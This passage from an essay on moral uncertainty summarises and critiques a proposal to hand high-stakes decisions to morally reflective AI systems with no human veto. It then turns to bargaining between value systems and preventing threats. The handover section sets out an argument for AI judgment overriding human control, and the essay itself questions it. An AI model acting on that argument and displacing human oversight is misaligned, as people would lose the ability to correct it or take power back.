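*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) makes the more radical proposal that humans should eventually leave most high-stakes decisions to AI systems that examine moral arguments carefully and change their priorities in response. The systems would follow the true moral theory if there is one, and otherwise act like a parliament of the theories that people would reach on reflection. In the essay's example, 50% of the seats go to totalists, 30% to people who see no moral reason to create extra happy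 people (a person-affecting view), and 20% to people who think an extra life is good only above some level of welfare.

Bentham's Bulldog expects such systems to be wiser, faster and more virtuous than people, who often ignore moral conclusions they accept. Bentham's Bulldog also guesses that a world run on a compromise between reasonable theories would have less than 10% of the value of an optimal world, and that an unguided world would have less than 10% of the value of the compromise. On those figures, an unguided world is worth less than 1% of an optimal one. If a failed handover led to an empty future, a 1% chance of reaching the optimal world would be enough to justify the attempt. But if failure were as bad as the optimal world is good, the chance would have to be slightly above 50%. The ratios also favour theories on which value keeps growing with resources. On a theory that counts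 a common-sense utopia as 80% of the best possible future, people have much less to gain from a handover.

Under the essay's conditions, the systems must be aligned, coherent, good at philosophy and unwilling to lock in their current values, and they must first do well on smaller decisions. Testing philosophical ability is hard, though. Bentham's Bulldog suggests surveying professional philosophers and building benchmarks, but also notes that philosophers disagree about the questions the systems would have to settle. A panel that disagrees about population ethics can more easily judge whether an argument is clever than whether its conclusion is right.

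One objection is that a handover would disenfranchise humanity. Bentham's Bulldog replies that nearly all future minds may be digital, so keeping humans in charge would disenfranchise far more beings. This will persuade only people who already give digital minds considerable weight. Bentham's Bulldog adds that humans could keep the solar system while AI systems decide how to use the rest of space, which is a real concession to the common-sense view.

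Another objection is that people might find the systems' conclusions alien. The reply is that values will drift anyway unless somebody locks them in, and lock-in would be worse. But someone can reasonably prefer a drift slow enough for people to follow and resist.

Bentham's Bulldog also rejects letting humans keep a veto, arguing that giving an amateur a veto over chess champion Magnus Carlsen's moves wouldn't improve his play. But unlike ethics, chess has a result that everyone can check. The most serious problem is that people may be unable to take power back once they hand it over, whereas if they keep it, they can still hand it over later. Bentham's Bulldog wants an early handover to be legally reversible, but that protects people only while the systems in charge respect the law. The proposal therefore scores poorly for reversibility, though it scores well for reflection.

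### Sharing the future

Leaving people the solar system while others use the distant galaxies is an example of a broader value change, the spread of norms of compromise. Forethought thinks trade between people with different moral views is the most likely way to reach a "mostly-great" future, one with most of the achievable value. How much these people can gain from trade depends on what each view requires.

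Suppose one group wants a common-sense utopia and can get 95% of what it wants from 1% of all resources, while another group values every unit of resources equally. If a fair coin decided which group controlled everything, each could expect 50% of its ideal. If they instead agree to give the first group 1% of the resources and the second 99%, the first gets 95% of its ideal and the second gets 99%.

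Suppose that both groups value every unit equally but want different things. An even split gives each group 50%, no better than the coin flip. They gain only if some "hybrid good" is worth more than half as much to each group as its own favourite use of the same resources. For example, a society whose members are both blissful and wise might appeal to people who value bliss and people who value wisdom. Forethought doubts that such overlaps are common among views that value unlimited resources, because the most efficient way to produce value on each view is probably very specific. Similar views can be harder to reconcile than dissimilar ones. Two people who want the universe to worship different gods have little to offer each other, but either might easily make a deal with an environmentalist.

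How well such a view fares therefore depends mostly on the resources its supporters start with. Forethought roughly guesses that if 0.1% of people have the right altruistic preferences, they will make up about 1% of the people whose wants keep growing with their resources. If what they want overlaps little with what others want, trade would leave them with about 1% of what they hoped for.

This reasoning leads to the first of two recommendations that Forethought draws from its uncertainty about value: give a small share of resources to the views that can be satisfied with few resources. Quite different methods support this recommendation. Suppose the three theories from Forethought's comparison of possible futures each have a credence of one third and are scaled by their content, so that the best future is worth 10,000 on the unbounded theory and 1 on each bounded one. Suppose also that a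 common-sense utopia adds 0.8 on each bounded theory, and that those theories would otherwise get nothing. Under MEC, setting aside resources for the utopia is then worthwhile if it takes less than 0.016% of the total. One galaxy among billions is far less than that. Under equal range or bargaining, the share could be much larger.

Two things could undermine the bargain. People with modest wants may develop unlimited ones after they become very rich, so the timing of the bargain matters. Some people also care about what happens everywhere. A share of the galaxies is no use to someone with a suffering-focused view if the other owners fill theirs with misery, and Bentham's Bulldog concedes that most people might be horrified if the best use of distant space turned out to be an enormous population of barely worthwhile lives. These people want limits on how others use their shares, and the others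 will lose more by accepting such limits than by giving up a few stars.

### Preventing threats

The other recommendation is to prevent people from carrying out threats that destroy value, even if prevention requires large sacrifices. When groups with different values can bargain, they can also extort each other. Someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to mistreat a great many of them unless an animal lover hands over resources. Either the animal lover loses the resources or the animals suffer.

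A small number of such cases could do enormous damage. Suppose that 99% of resources produce 1 unit of good each and that executed threats use the other 1%. If a unit of resources spent on harm does 1 unit of damage, the future keeps 98% of its potential value. If it does 100 units of damage, because suffering counts for more or is cheaper to produce, the total is slightly below zero. Forethought considers what trade would achieve on different kinds of view:

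| If the correct view has | When threats use a small but meaningful share of resources | When nobody carries out threats |
|---|---|---|
| An upper limit on value, with goods and bads weighed together and bads not counting for much more | Mostly-great future likely | Likely |
| The same, but bads count for much more | Unlikely | Much more hopeful |
| An upper limit on goods, with bads added up separately | Unlikely, and at best about zero | Much more hopeful |
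| No upper limit | Uncertain at best, and unlikely if bads count for much more | Still unlikely unless it combines well with other views |

In the third row, once goods have reached their limit, adding more of them can't make up for the bads. If bads have an equally large limit and the future reaches both limits, the total is zero. If bads have no limit, the total is probably negative.

Preventing executed threats is good on all three theories in the running example, though it matters most on the suffering-focused view. Any method that respects unanimous verdicts will therefore rank it above doing nothing, as long as prevention doesn't take too many resources or become too oppressive. The practical side is much less certain. Forethought says it has not studied threats in depth, and that researchers hesitate to publish on them because spreading the idea can make threats more likely. It is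 also unclear whether a legal system that reliably stopped threats would be stable and acceptable to everyone. Prevention also requires distinguishing threats from ordinary hard bargaining, a problem Bostrom left open for his parliament.

### Checking a claim that a value change is robust

Supporters of a value change often call it robust when they mean only that it would work in many possible futures. Baumann, for example, thinks that winning people over to one's own values is robustly good because they will then act on those values. That is robustness to facts, judged by a single theory. Five questions help to test whether a change is also robust to moral uncertainty:

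1. What is its sign on each theory? Use the forecast that a well-informed supporter of that theory would make, including the chance that the change leads somewhere its promoters don't intend.
2. Which common scale does the ranking assume? Try at least one other, since a change of scale was enough to reverse the order of Forethought's safety-focused and upside-focused options.
3. Does one credence decide the result? Move each credence by a few percentage points, then add a high-stakes theory at 1%, along with its mirror image.
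4. Which methods favour it? Include one that responds to stakes and one that limits them, because the two can react differently to the same news, as they did when Rethink Priorities raised the scale of the Cassandra Fund tenfold.
5. Would people who hold rival theories pay to stop it? If so, include their opposition in the forecast, and look for a narrower version that they would accept.
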